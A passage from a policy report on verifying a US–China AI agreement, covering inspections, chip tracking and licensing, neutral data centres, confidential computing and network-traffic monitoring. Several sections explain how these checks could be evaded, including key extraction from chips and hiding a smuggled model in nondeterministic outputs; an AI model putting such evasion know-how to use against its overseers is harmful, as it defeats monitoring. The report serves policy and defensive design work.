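Trade secrets probably did more damage indirectly. Companies asked for tight limits on what inspectors could see. Those limits made the inspections less likely to catch a cheat, which gave officials a better reason to call the protocol useless. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the American decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". But even a sympathetic government would have struggled to explain why companies should accept any risk for inspections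 that it expected to find nothing. The CWC, by contrast, could offer the chemical industry a credible regime, and it penalized staying out.

### How an AI laboratory differs from a chemical plant

AI resembles the chemical case in that the largest training runs need big sites, so inspectors would have a manageable list of places to visit. But the most valuable thing at those sites, the model weights, is more like a bacterial strain than a chemical process. Someone who steals the weights can start using them on hardware they already own, while someone who learns how a plant makes a pesticide still has to build a plant.

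The value is also concentrated in very few companies, which weakens some of the CWC's protections because they rely on there being many. Under the CWC, governments report some production figures as national totals, and the inspecting organisation tries to store data in a form that does not directly identify the plant. Suppose only two American laboratories carried out runs above the agreed size, and the government published their combined total. Each could subtract its own figure to learn the other's. With three laboratories, each could learn the combined figure for the other two.

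Monitoring would also be far more frequent than it is for chemical facilities, where 40 inspections a year among 200 sites means an average of one visit to each every five years. Large AI clusters work too quickly for that, so monitors would need reports from them all year round.

Chemical inspectors can compare a sample with a library of known weapons agents and ignore everything else. An AI monitor can count operations, but no comparable library exists for dangerous training runs. If the count looks wrong, the company may have to explain what it was doing, which could reveal an unpublished method. Technology that hides the data from the tester might help, and a later section examines it.

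Finally, a government may treat its leading laboratories as national-security assets. Fist and colleagues expect model weights and research advances to become more attractive to foreign intelligence services as AI takes over more AI research. They want American agencies to help companies track and mislead spies. In the chemical case, the Commerce Department stood between inspectors and companies mainly to protect commercial interests. With AI, security agencies might refuse access that a company would have granted.

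Chinese companies would have different things to protect. Several of them publish their model weights, so theft of the weights would do them little harm. They might be more reluctant to disclose where they trained the models. According to Fist and colleagues, the White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, through cloud services that American rules allow. Disclosing such records could help the United States close this gap in its export controls. China might ask for looser controls in return, much as some delegations did in the biological talks.

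### Showing source code to governments

Software companies have some experience showing secrets to suspicious governments. In 2003 Microsoft began letting governments read the source code (the instructions that engineers turn into a working program) of Windows. After Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance, the company opened "transparency centres" in several countries, including Belgium, Singapore and China. Officials could examine the code there on Microsoft's terms, but could not take it away.

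This let Microsoft answer fears of hidden back doors without handing over its main product. But China, which had joined the programme in 2003, still barred Windows 8 from government purchases in 2014.

Britain went further with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, which it paid for and staffed with people with British security clearances. The centre's engineers looked for weaknesses in the equipment Huawei sold to British phone networks. From 2014 a board led by British security officials oversaw the work.

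They found many defects. In 2018 the board reported that the centre could not confirm that the code it had examined matched the code running in British networks. In 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks. British officials blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had caused them.

Years of access had given Britain detailed knowledge of Huawei's software, but not the confidence in it that Huawei wanted. In July 2020 the government told operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was new American sanctions, which threatened Huawei's supply of chips and made its future products harder to assess. An AI inspectorate would face a similar technical problem, because a laboratory could show it one training program and run a different one.

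Microsoft and Huawei also had a strong incentive to let governments examine their code, because they were selling to those governments. AI laboratories would lack this incentive. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so opening their systems to Chinese inspectors would win them no customers there.

### What companies stand to gain and lose

Verification would appeal to a laboratory mainly because it could bind the laboratory's competitors. Fist and colleagues point out that American rules without an international agreement could put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. A laboratory that wanted to slow down for safety reasons would have the same problem with its domestic rivals. Verification would give it some assurance that they were slowing down too. Several employees of AI companies asked governments to help pace development in a July 2026 appeal,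 discussed later.

Some of the equipment could also benefit companies enough to offset its cost. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that building verification into hardware overlaps with the work needed to protect advanced models from theft and tampering. A cloud company could use the same features to show customers that nobody had read their data.

Companies would have to pay for equipment, staff and interrupted work. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the CWC's paperwork to burden small chemical companies most, relative to their size. In AI, the costs would probably be hardest on smaller cloud operators, while they would be minor for a laboratory spending billions on a cluster. The large laboratory has more to fear from exposure of its methods. It may also gain if the rules keep smaller competitors out, so its support for an agreement doesn't necessarily mean the rules are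 well designed.

Developers have become more open to some kinds of outside access. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models with some safeguards relaxed. The next month both said they had let American and British government testers look for weaknesses in their systems, with more access than ordinary users have. That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which provides for outside evaluation of the riskiest models. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

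These commitments mostly concern how finished or nearly finished models behave. They involve testers the companies chose or governments they regard as friendly, so they give little indication of whether the companies would let a rival state's inspectors see their computing records. A company that publishes a model's weights also does not necessarily explain how it made them. In 2026 Nvidia led a letter supporting open-weight models as a contribution to open science, but Fist and colleagues find that developers of both open and closed models disclose very little about their methods.

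### Could laboratories share more at little cost?

Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about what drives AI progress and how far they have automated their own research. Publishing industry-wide figures should not change who is ahead, because most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical trends. Companies have also published similar information before. OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how a model's abilities depend on its size, data and computation.

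They make an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies have not matched, and they oppose a legal duty to publish this technical information. They say some of it may be suitable only for the US government. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, takes a similar approach to risk. Developers would publish their safety frameworks but send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

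Companies would find it hard to judge what is safe to disclose, because they cannot be sure which of their methods rivals have already discovered, and asking would give the methods away. Industry-wide averages may be harmless, but verification needs figures for particular companies and sites, which reveal more. When the leading companies are only months ahead of their rivals, even a method that everyone will discover by next year can be worth protecting now.

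A laboratory also has an incentive to describe an ordinary technique as a breakthrough, and a secretariat could not easily check this without seeing the technique. The CWC avoids much of this dispute by letting the company say what is confidential while still requiring enough evidence to show that it is not making weapons. An AI agreement could similarly let a laboratory keep its training method secret if monitors could confirm the number of operations by some other means.

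## What control over territory and hardware would states give up?

A government may object to verification even if no secrets leak, because outsiders would decide things that it normally decides alone. Such objections are usually called sovereignty concerns, and there are at least three kinds: foreign officials would enter national territory, someone abroad might control hardware that the country depends on, and a body that the government does not control might write the rules or judge whether the government has kept them.

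Reducing one of these concessions can increase another. If chips reported on their own activity, fewer inspectors would need to visit, but the country using the chips would depend more on whoever designed the reporting function.

### Foreign inspectors and domestic law

The CWC obliges its members to admit inspectors but makes some allowance for their own laws. In a challenge inspection, the host must allow as much access as it can, taking into account any constitutional duties concerning property and searches. This matters in the United States, where the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as people from unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that even workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in.

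Under the 1998 law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) into effect in the United States, officials must first ask a site's owner for consent. If the owner refuses, which they can do for any reason, the officials need a warrant. For a routine inspection, they can get an administrative warrant by showing a judge how the site was selected. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause to suspect a violation. The best evidence of a violation may be an intelligence report that the accusing state will not show to an American judge.

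The same law lets the president deny any inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad. The treaty gives its members no general right to refuse an inspection on security grounds, and it allows no reservations to its articles. A president who used this power could therefore comply with domestic law and still break the treaty. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows what would happen after such a refusal.

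Exceptions like these tend to spread, because a state that has made one has weak grounds for objecting when others do the same. India and Russia reportedly adopted their own limits on taking samples abroad after the American law passed. If enough members did this, inspectors would have to rely on whatever analysis they could do on site while the host watched.

After the 1991 Gulf War revealed a secret Iraqi nuclear programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) drew up a model Additional Protocol, an agreement giving its inspectors more information and access to more places. The United States accepted the whole text but added an exclusion for "activities with direct national security significance" and associated places and information. It decides for itself what the exclusion covers. Countries without nuclear weapons get no comparable exclusion in their protocols. China's protocol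 is narrower than the American one and deals mainly with its nuclear trade with those countries.

Governments can also object to particular inspectors. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, about a third of the core team working there. Its safeguards agreement gave it the right to do this, although the agency said Iran had used that right in a way that seriously damaged inspections.

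In the reference agreement, the two countries would probably demand the same exceptions. If the United States excluded anything of direct national security significance, China could do the same, and each would decide alone which of its data centres qualified. Chinese law would also create obstacles. The Data Security Law, for example, forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval, so China would probably want its own officials to act as intermediaries between companies and any inspectors.

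Legal procedure takes time too. Under the CWC, a host can hold challenge inspectors outside a site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. At the chip speed used earlier, a cluster of 500,000 chips could complete three-quarters of a run of 10²⁶ operations in that time. Negotiators could shorten the wait by having courts approve inspections of declared sites in advance, as a condition of the operator's permit to run a large cluster. They could also borrow a CWC rule that requires a host restricting access to make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way. That rule would keep the national-security exception but make it more burdensome to use.

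### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip the company sold in China. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone control them.

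The regulator's public statement gave no technical evidence. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the statement cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) says the mention of lawmakers' calls apparently referred to the Chip Security Act, a bill then before Congress. China also wanted its companies to buy more Chinese chips, so the summons may have had an industrial motive.

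The regulator does not appear to have published a finding on the H20, and trade has since shrunk for other reasons. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200, a more powerful chip that it had licences to export to China. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips brought in $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter.

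Nvidia could not have settled the matter by handing over a chip, because engineers would have to photograph and strip away its dozens of layers one at a time, which destroys it. Harack and colleagues add that no known method can prove that two chips are identical, so finding nothing wrong with one is weak evidence about the others.

Destroying a random sample of chips to inspect them would help only against widespread tampering. If a manufacturer had altered one chip in ten, a buyer who took apart 44 of them would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. But if the manufacturer had altered a single chip in a shipment of 100,000, destroying 1,000 would give the buyer only a 1 per cent chance of finding it. That one chip could be enough to compromise a whole cluster if it gave an outsider a way in.

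### Built-in functions or separate equipment?

This problem affects any agreement that relies on on-chip mechanisms, which are verification functions built into the AI chip. The main alternative is off-chip mechanisms, which are separate devices that measure power, record network traffic or enclose the hardware. Harack and colleagues compare them in ways that the following table simplifies:

| | On-chip | Off-chip |
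|---|---|---|
| Resistance to tampering by the host | Potentially high, because the function sits deep inside a very complex chip | Depends on seals, sensors and inspections around the device |
| Time to deploy a new function | At least a few years, as new chips replace old ones | Perhaps several months with a concentrated effort |
| Can the other side look for hidden functions? | Not in a finished leading-edge chip that it wants to keep using | Yes, if engineers build the device from simpler components |

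On-chip mechanisms are hard for a host to alter because chips are so complex, but that complexity also makes it hard for the host to understand the chips well enough to trust them.

The chip's manufacturer determines whether the host or the monitoring state has more to fear. If a Chinese data centre uses Nvidia chips, China must worry about functions that an American company may have hidden in them, but if it uses Huawei chips, the United States must worry that they don't report everything. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification. The two countries could avoid this problem by monitoring each other's chips from design to manufacture, but that would expose the trade secrets of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

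Off-chip devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing. Engineers from both countries could design them together and have them made in an older factory that both countries could watch. If the chip was simple enough, the engineers could also examine it afterwards. Harack and colleagues also raise the possibility of installing two devices that neither side fully trusts, one from each country. Both would produce a coded record of the same network traffic, but only the host's device would keep a readable copy. If the codes differed, both countries would know something was wrong.

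The estimate of several months is probably optimistic for a system meant to withstand a determined state. Baker and colleagues say that engineers have yet to identify, design or make suitable network taps, among other things, and they think the strongest versions would require redesigned hardware next to the chips. Simpler components are also slower, so a device that handles the traffic between thousands of AI chips might reduce their performance. Off-chip equipment still looks like the better choice between rivals, because a government that fears it could be used for spying can at least help build it and inspect the result.

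Some Nvidia chips already have security features that verification could use, so an agreement might not have to wait for new chips. But Nvidia designed those features alone, and Chinese officials would have the same doubts about them as about the H20.

### Location checks on exported chips

The United States has moved towards requiring one such function without an international agreement. It restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

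The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters check where their chips end up. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows facility inspections, statements by the companies, or "pings" that a chip must answer. Foreign buyers would give up different kinds of sovereignty depending on the method, since inspections would bring auditors onto their premises and pings would put a reporting function in their hardware.

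A ping limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply. A server in a known place sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip is no more than 100 kilometres away. A smuggled chip can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it cannot seem nearer. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server there. The check fails if someone extracts the key and copies it to a machine in Singapore, and Harack and colleagues report serious doubts about how well current chips protect their keys.

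Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, although it could not distinguish Singapore from the data centres across the strait in Malaysia. Harack and colleagues see some benefit in imprecision, because exact locations would endanger military sites. But a rival could use satellites to search a circle with a 20-mile radius, which covers only about 3,200 square kilometres. Harack and colleagues also suggest recording which government takes responsibility for a chip instead of where the chip is, and allowing challenge inspections to test the claim.

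The American chip industry's trade association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that the company could meet the requirements. Later that month Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date.

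The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 its backers secured the last approval they needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, confirms that the House's version includes the Act and that Congress was on course to pass the defence bill within days.

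The details may still leave the Commerce Department much discretion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March 2026 version that gave the department a year to require a checking mechanism and let it choose periodic audits instead of pings. Rehman, who has no experience in law, objects that companies could move incriminating items off-site before an audit they knew was coming. That seems right for audits on a fixed schedule, though the department could make them random.

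China opposes the plan. When Congress moved to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

Experience with location checks could help a future agreement by showing how well they work at scale. It could also hurt, because Chinese officials would associate the checks with American export controls. If the United States later proposed the same checks as a neutral means of verification, China would have reason to ask who else received the data. A reciprocal agreement would need a separate system, with equal access for both countries and a ban on using its records to enforce export controls.

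### Chips that need permission to run

Unlike a location check, which only reports on a chip, a licensing system would let the monitoring state enforce a limit as well as watch for violations. A lock in the chip or its server rack would check for a digitally signed permit, which might cover a certain number of days or operations. When the permit ran out, the lock would slow or stop the chip until it received a new one.

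Harack and colleagues describe three ways to control the permits, which have very different consequences if a state leaves the agreement:

| Who issues permits | If the monitored state leaves | Main political objection |
|---|---|---|
| The monitored state, while the other side watches | Its chips keep working | It gives up little by leaving |
| The monitoring state | Its chips stop when their permits expire, unless it can break the locks | A rival can shut down hardware that it depends on |
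| Several parties together | It probably gets no more permits | Parties with a veto can abuse it, and attackers can target the places that store the keys |

Letting the monitored state control the computers that license its chips is the easiest option to accept. The monitoring state would need proof that it was seeing every license and that no chip could run without one. It would learn about violations but could not prevent them. The monitored state could also hide the licensing computers so that nobody could bomb them.

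Giving the monitoring state control over a country's AI chips would deter that country from leaving the agreement, which is both the purpose of such control and the main reason to refuse it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member withdraw on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. A right to withdraw would mean much less if a rival could then switch off the country's AI chips, some of which might be running hospitals, banks or air defences. Harack and colleagues compare mutual licensing to nuclear deterrence, in which each side accepts that it is vulnerable to the other. The comparison is imperfect because the country with more licensed chips would lose more.

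The length of a permit determines how long a country could keep using its chips after leaving the agreement. Suppose a country with 100,000 licensed chips renews all its permits for 30 days and leaves the next day. At the chip speed used earlier, it could finish one more run of 10²⁶ operations before the permits expired. Seven-day permits would limit it to about a quarter as many operations. But short permits would let a technical fault or a diplomatic quarrel stop legitimate work within a week.

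A state that left the agreement would also try to break the locks. Harack and colleagues think engineers might easily rewire a simple lock on a rack, while a mature on-chip lock could be extremely hard to defeat. The most enforceable lock is therefore on the chip, the part of the hardware that the monitored state can least inspect.

Under shared control, several parties would each hold a share of a secret key, and enough of them would have to take part to issue a permit. Suppose the United States, China and three neutral countries each held one of five shares. If all five had to agree, either rival could block every permit, and destroying a single share would end licensing. If any three were enough, the neutral countries could issue permits against the wishes of both rivals. If four were needed, the neutral countries would need one rival's help to issue a permit, and neither rival could block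 one alone. But China could still block American permits by persuading one neutral country to refuse, and the United States could do the same to China, so the neutral countries would come under heavy pressure in any crisis.

Baker and colleagues are cautious about using one mechanism for both verification and enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Licensing would be excessive for the reference agreement, because the agreement sets no limit to enforce and late detection would deprive the other side of a warning. Licensing would make more sense for an agreement that banned runs above a certain size, if the parties thought a single violation could be irreversible.

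The location of hardware can have a similar effect. A host country can seize a data centre by force, even if foreign guards protect it as they would an embassy. A government that puts some of its chips in a neutral country therefore commits itself to staying in the agreement, because it could lose the chips by leaving.

### Who does the checking?

The two countries could check each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. Each would see the evidence through inspectors it trusted, without having to accept an outside body's judgement. But each would also have to admit inspectors employed by its rival's government, and every disputed finding would become a quarrel between the two countries.

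An international inspectorate could employ people from other countries and report only its conclusions. These measures protect the host only if the inspectorate can keep governments from using its staff and equipment, as UNSCOM's experience shows. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether AI needs such a body, but think institutions are most useful when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together. The reference agreement would have only two parties, but it would need the cooperation of third countries, such as Malaysia, that host very large sites.

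Harack and colleagues also describe indirect checking, in which an international organisation judges whether a country's own regulator is enforcing the agreed standards. Civil aviation, shipping and finance already have versions of this. The inspected state usually prefers it because foreigners see less, but the other states get weaker evidence. Indirect checking might be enough for a third country with a few commercial sites, but it would do little to reassure the United States if it suspected the Chinese government itself of cheating, or China if it suspected the US government.

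Brazil and Argentina combine inspections of each other with international inspections. In 1991, after long being suspicious of each other's nuclear programmes, they set up a joint agency called ABACC, through which each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. The IAEA also inspects the sites and draws its own conclusions. The two countries had begun to reconcile before they created ABACC, so their example is more useful for learning how to organise inspections than how to overcome hostility.

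In the reference agreement, a similar arrangement could let American and Chinese inspectors visit declared sites together with staff from the joint secretariat. Each country would get evidence from its own people, and third countries would deal mainly with the secretariat. The two governments would still have to decide who could declare a violation. If each had a veto, neither would have to accept an unfavourable finding, but the secretariat could never formally find either in breach. The secretariat might be more useful if it published the facts and left each government to draw its own conclusion.

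A body that decides by majority vote can take on powers that some of its members oppose. In 2018, members of the CWC voted 82 to 24 to let the inspecting organisation identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Until then, its main job had been to establish whether chemical weapons had been used. Russia argued that the organisation was exceeding its mandate and voted against the change, but could not stop it.

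AI makes this problem harder because the threshold would have to be revised often as algorithms improved. If each revision required a new treaty, the US Senate might take years to approve it. If the secretariat could lower the threshold alone, it would decide which companies in the United States and China had to declare their work. As a compromise, the secretariat could propose a new threshold that would take effect after a few months unless either country objected. This would keep the decision with the two governments, but either could block every revision.

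### Concentrated power and unequal obligations

An inspectorate with data on every large AI project would be valuable to anyone who gained control of it, and more so if it could switch chips off. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could centralise information and power. Their safeguards include limiting verification to very large uses of computing (thousands of chips running for months) and using techniques that keep the underlying data confidential.

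Some of the danger is domestic, because a government that could require a permit for every large cluster in its territory would have a new way to control its own companies, universities and critics. Treaty language about foreign rivals would not prevent this. Harack and colleagues favour designs in which the monitored party keeps control of its hardware and data and only proves what it has done. This reduces what a captured inspectorate could take, but it also gives up the power to stop a violation.

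States with few chips have a different complaint, which is that a threshold can apply to everyone and still affect countries unequally. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is more openly unequal, since it recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires its other members to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. India never joined, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, one of its senior politicians, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". The national-security exclusion in the American Additional Protocol reflects the same division.

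Location checks on chips already apply unequally across countries. Nvidia's new requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States, so a company in Malaysia has to let American officials audit where its chips are, while an American competitor does not. The United States can justify this as a response to smuggling, but Malaysia had no say in it.

The complaint is weaker against the reference agreement, because a country with no large data centre would have nothing to declare and nearly all the burden would fall on the United States and China. The complaint would be stronger against a cap, which would stop poorer countries from building large models after the leading countries had built theirs. The poorer countries could argue that the leaders should give something in return, as the nuclear treaty promises access to civilian nuclear technology.

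Access to chips or finished models is an obvious incentive to offer states in return for accepting monitoring. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how customers used their chips, governments might not need to ban sales to whole countries. A country that now gets few advanced chips might accept monitoring in order to get more, especially if it could choose between suppliers. If every supplier answered to the same government, a country that accepted the chips would also have to accept that government's rules, which could change after the data centres were built.

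## Can technology prove compliance without exposing secrets?

Many of the secrets that make governments and companies resist inspection are useless to an honest inspector, who needs to know how the chips were used, not what the model weights contain. Daley's idea of filterability and much of the technical research on AI verification depend on separating these two kinds of information.

In the ideal system Harack and colleagues describe, only a computer's owner can observe what it does, but the owner can later prove exactly and completely what it did. No existing system achieves this. They think engineers could come close within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

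### Information barriers

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector can confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement also reveals the warhead's design. An information barrier is an instrument that takes the detailed measurement, compares it with agreed criteria, and shows only a green or red light.

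Both sides then have to trust the instrument. The host worries that it might store or transmit the measurement, and the inspector worries that it might show green no matter what is in the container. According to *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. The draft quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

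Some researchers have tried to avoid modern electronics. A group at Princeton built an information barrier using a 1970s processor, which is simple enough to study closely and was probably not designed with warhead inspections in mind.

A 2014 proposal hides the measurement with arithmetic instead. The host secretly preloads each radiation detector with a count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. If the warhead should add 300 to a detector and the agreed total is 1,000, the host preloads 700. The inspector sees 1,000 on every detector and learns that the warhead matches a reference warhead, but not that it added 300. To stop the host from preloading false counts, the inspector decides at random which detectors to use on which warhead.

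AI offers fewer physical quantities to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the neutron detectors that inspectors used under the INF Treaty to tell missile types apart, and argues that no comparable method can detect in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. The reference agreement avoids part of this difficulty because it concerns a count of operations, which monitors can compare with the number of chips and the power they draw.

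### Testing secret records in a sealed data centre

The scheme Harack and colleagues propose relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Under one common standard, it is 64 characters long, whether the file holds a sentence or an entire AI model. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code or to find a second file with the same code.

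The scheme would work as follows:

1. Engineers from both countries inspect the monitored state's data centre and a second, neutral one. Afterwards cameras and sensors watch the hardware for tampering.
2. While the monitored data centre works, equipment there calculates commitments to the code, the data and the results. The monitoring state receives the commitments and nothing else.
3. Later, the monitored state sends its records to the neutral data centre in encrypted form. Computers there recalculate the codes, and if these match the originals, nobody has altered the records.
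4. The monitoring state brings its tests. It can keep their content secret too, so that the other side cannot prepare for them.
5. The tests run on the records. Both governments receive the verdict, and the neutral data centre deletes the rest.

The commitments let the monitored state delay disclosure without gaining time to rewrite its records. A long delay would still deprive the monitoring state of its warning.

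For the reference agreement, the test would mainly involve accounting for chip time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a data centre keep a register of what its chips did, let the other side check it, and then show that too little unexplained time remains for a violation. At the chip speed used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the register accounted for 95 per cent of them, the other 3.6 million would be enough for only a twentieth of such a run. But unexplained time accumulates, so the same site would have enough for a full run after about 19 months, and twenty such sites would have enough in one month.

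Monitors could test a random sample of records instead of the whole register. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and monitors test *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, however many records there are. A random sample of 100 would have a more than 99 per cent chance of exposing a hidden run that took up 5 per cent of a site's records, provided that the tests reliably identify false records. Small frauds are much harder to catch. With 3,200 tests, monitors would have a 96 per cent chance of catching a state that falsified one record in a thousand, but only a 27 per cent chance if it falsified one in ten thousand.

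### Who would run the neutral data centre?

Harack and colleagues would place the centre under a third country or an international institution, preferably in a state not closely aligned with either side. Both governments would check the building and its equipment, and nothing would normally enter or leave unless both agreed. They expect the host to gain little power, because it would only provide a place to run tests. Putting centres in several countries would also stop any one host from threatening to shut down the system.

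Each side might fear that the other, or the host, would storm the building. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the centre's memory without the other's consent. A state leaving the agreement could then protect its secrets. The other side would still hold the commitments but could not read anything from them, so it could not complete any unfinished checks.

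A government that expected to fail a test could also wipe the memory and blame a security scare. Negotiators could reduce that temptation by requiring each state to keep its original records at home, resubmit them after any wipe, and accept that a refusal counts as a failed check.

Construction could begin now, but Harack and colleagues say some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They cite RAND research that found few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. A neutral data centre would be an unusually attractive target because it would hold both sides' secrets.

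Cankaya would put the testing facility inside the monitored data centre, so confidential records would never leave it, even encrypted. This would remove the need for a host country and make theft in transit impossible. But the monitoring state would have to rely on equipment in a building its rival controls, and the rival would keep that equipment if the agreement collapsed.

### Confidential computing

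Tests on secret data need a computer whose operator cannot look inside. Confidential computing provides one by creating a protected area, called an enclave, within the hardware. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages that outsiders can recognise as genuine. When an enclave starts, it creates a temporary key and encrypts everything it holds in memory. It also issues a signed commitment to the software it is running. Anyone can build the same software from its published source code, calculate the commitment themselves, and compare the two before sending any data.

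Two parties who distrust each other can both make this comparison. If both are satisfied that the software will release only the agreed result, they can give it their secrets.

Confidential computing is the most mature of the available methods. Recent Nvidia chips support it, and Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5 per cent, citing a 2023 Nvidia article. Anthropic notes that not all AI chips fully support it yet, and has explored a workaround in which only a small, trusted loading program handles decrypted data. The scheme proposed by Harack and colleagues requires confidential computing in the neutral data centre, but the monitored data centre can use network equipment instead.

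Checking such a system takes a lot of skilled labour. The security firm NCC Group (2025) needed ten consultants and 100 person-days to review Google's Private AI Compute, which uses similar protections. A government whose military secrets depended on the result would presumably want a much deeper review, repeated whenever the software changed.

The bigger problem is whom the users have to trust. Trask and colleagues explain that the operator of the computers and the manufacturer of the chips could defeat the protection by working together. Two companies renting computers from a third can reasonably dismiss that possibility, but the United States and China could not, because they distrust each other's chips. Harack and colleagues add that Nvidia did not design the feature on its H100 chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks, so guards and cameras would have to protect against them. *Mechanisms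 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also expresses doubt that existing chips are secure enough against well-resourced states.

### Recording network traffic

Another approach leaves the AI chips alone and records what passes through the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed for the links between a data centre and the outside world. It calculates commitments to all the traffic and sends only those to the monitoring state, which can later pick any of them. The operator must then produce the matching records for testing in a secure facility.

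The design works without a processor that both countries trust. A glass splitter copies the light in the cable that carries the commitments, so the operator receives everything that the monitoring state receives and can check that it contains no secrets. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result. The two countries would still need to inspect the splitters together, but a splitter can be as basic as two glass fibres fused side by side, with no circuits where anything could be hidden.

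This could have helped Iraq, whose technicians may have missed the antennas hidden in the American relay stations. With a splitter on the device's only output, the operator would need shielding and regular searches to make sure the device had no other way to send signals, but it would not have to recognise anything inside.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They calculate that the approach could work for clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips, using commercially available parts. So far they have only simulated it, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical data-centre link. Other engineers have built comparable traffic-cleaning devices that run at full speed, so the speed gap is probably an engineering problem.

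A more serious weakness is that AI models can give different outputs for the same input, which leaves some room to hide information in their answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an operator in full control of a very large cluster could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They think making the outputs exactly reproducible could nearly close this gap, and recent software has made progress towards that. The device would also detect secret work only when the results left the building, so monitors would still need a separate account of what the chips inside were doing.

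### Zero-knowledge proofs

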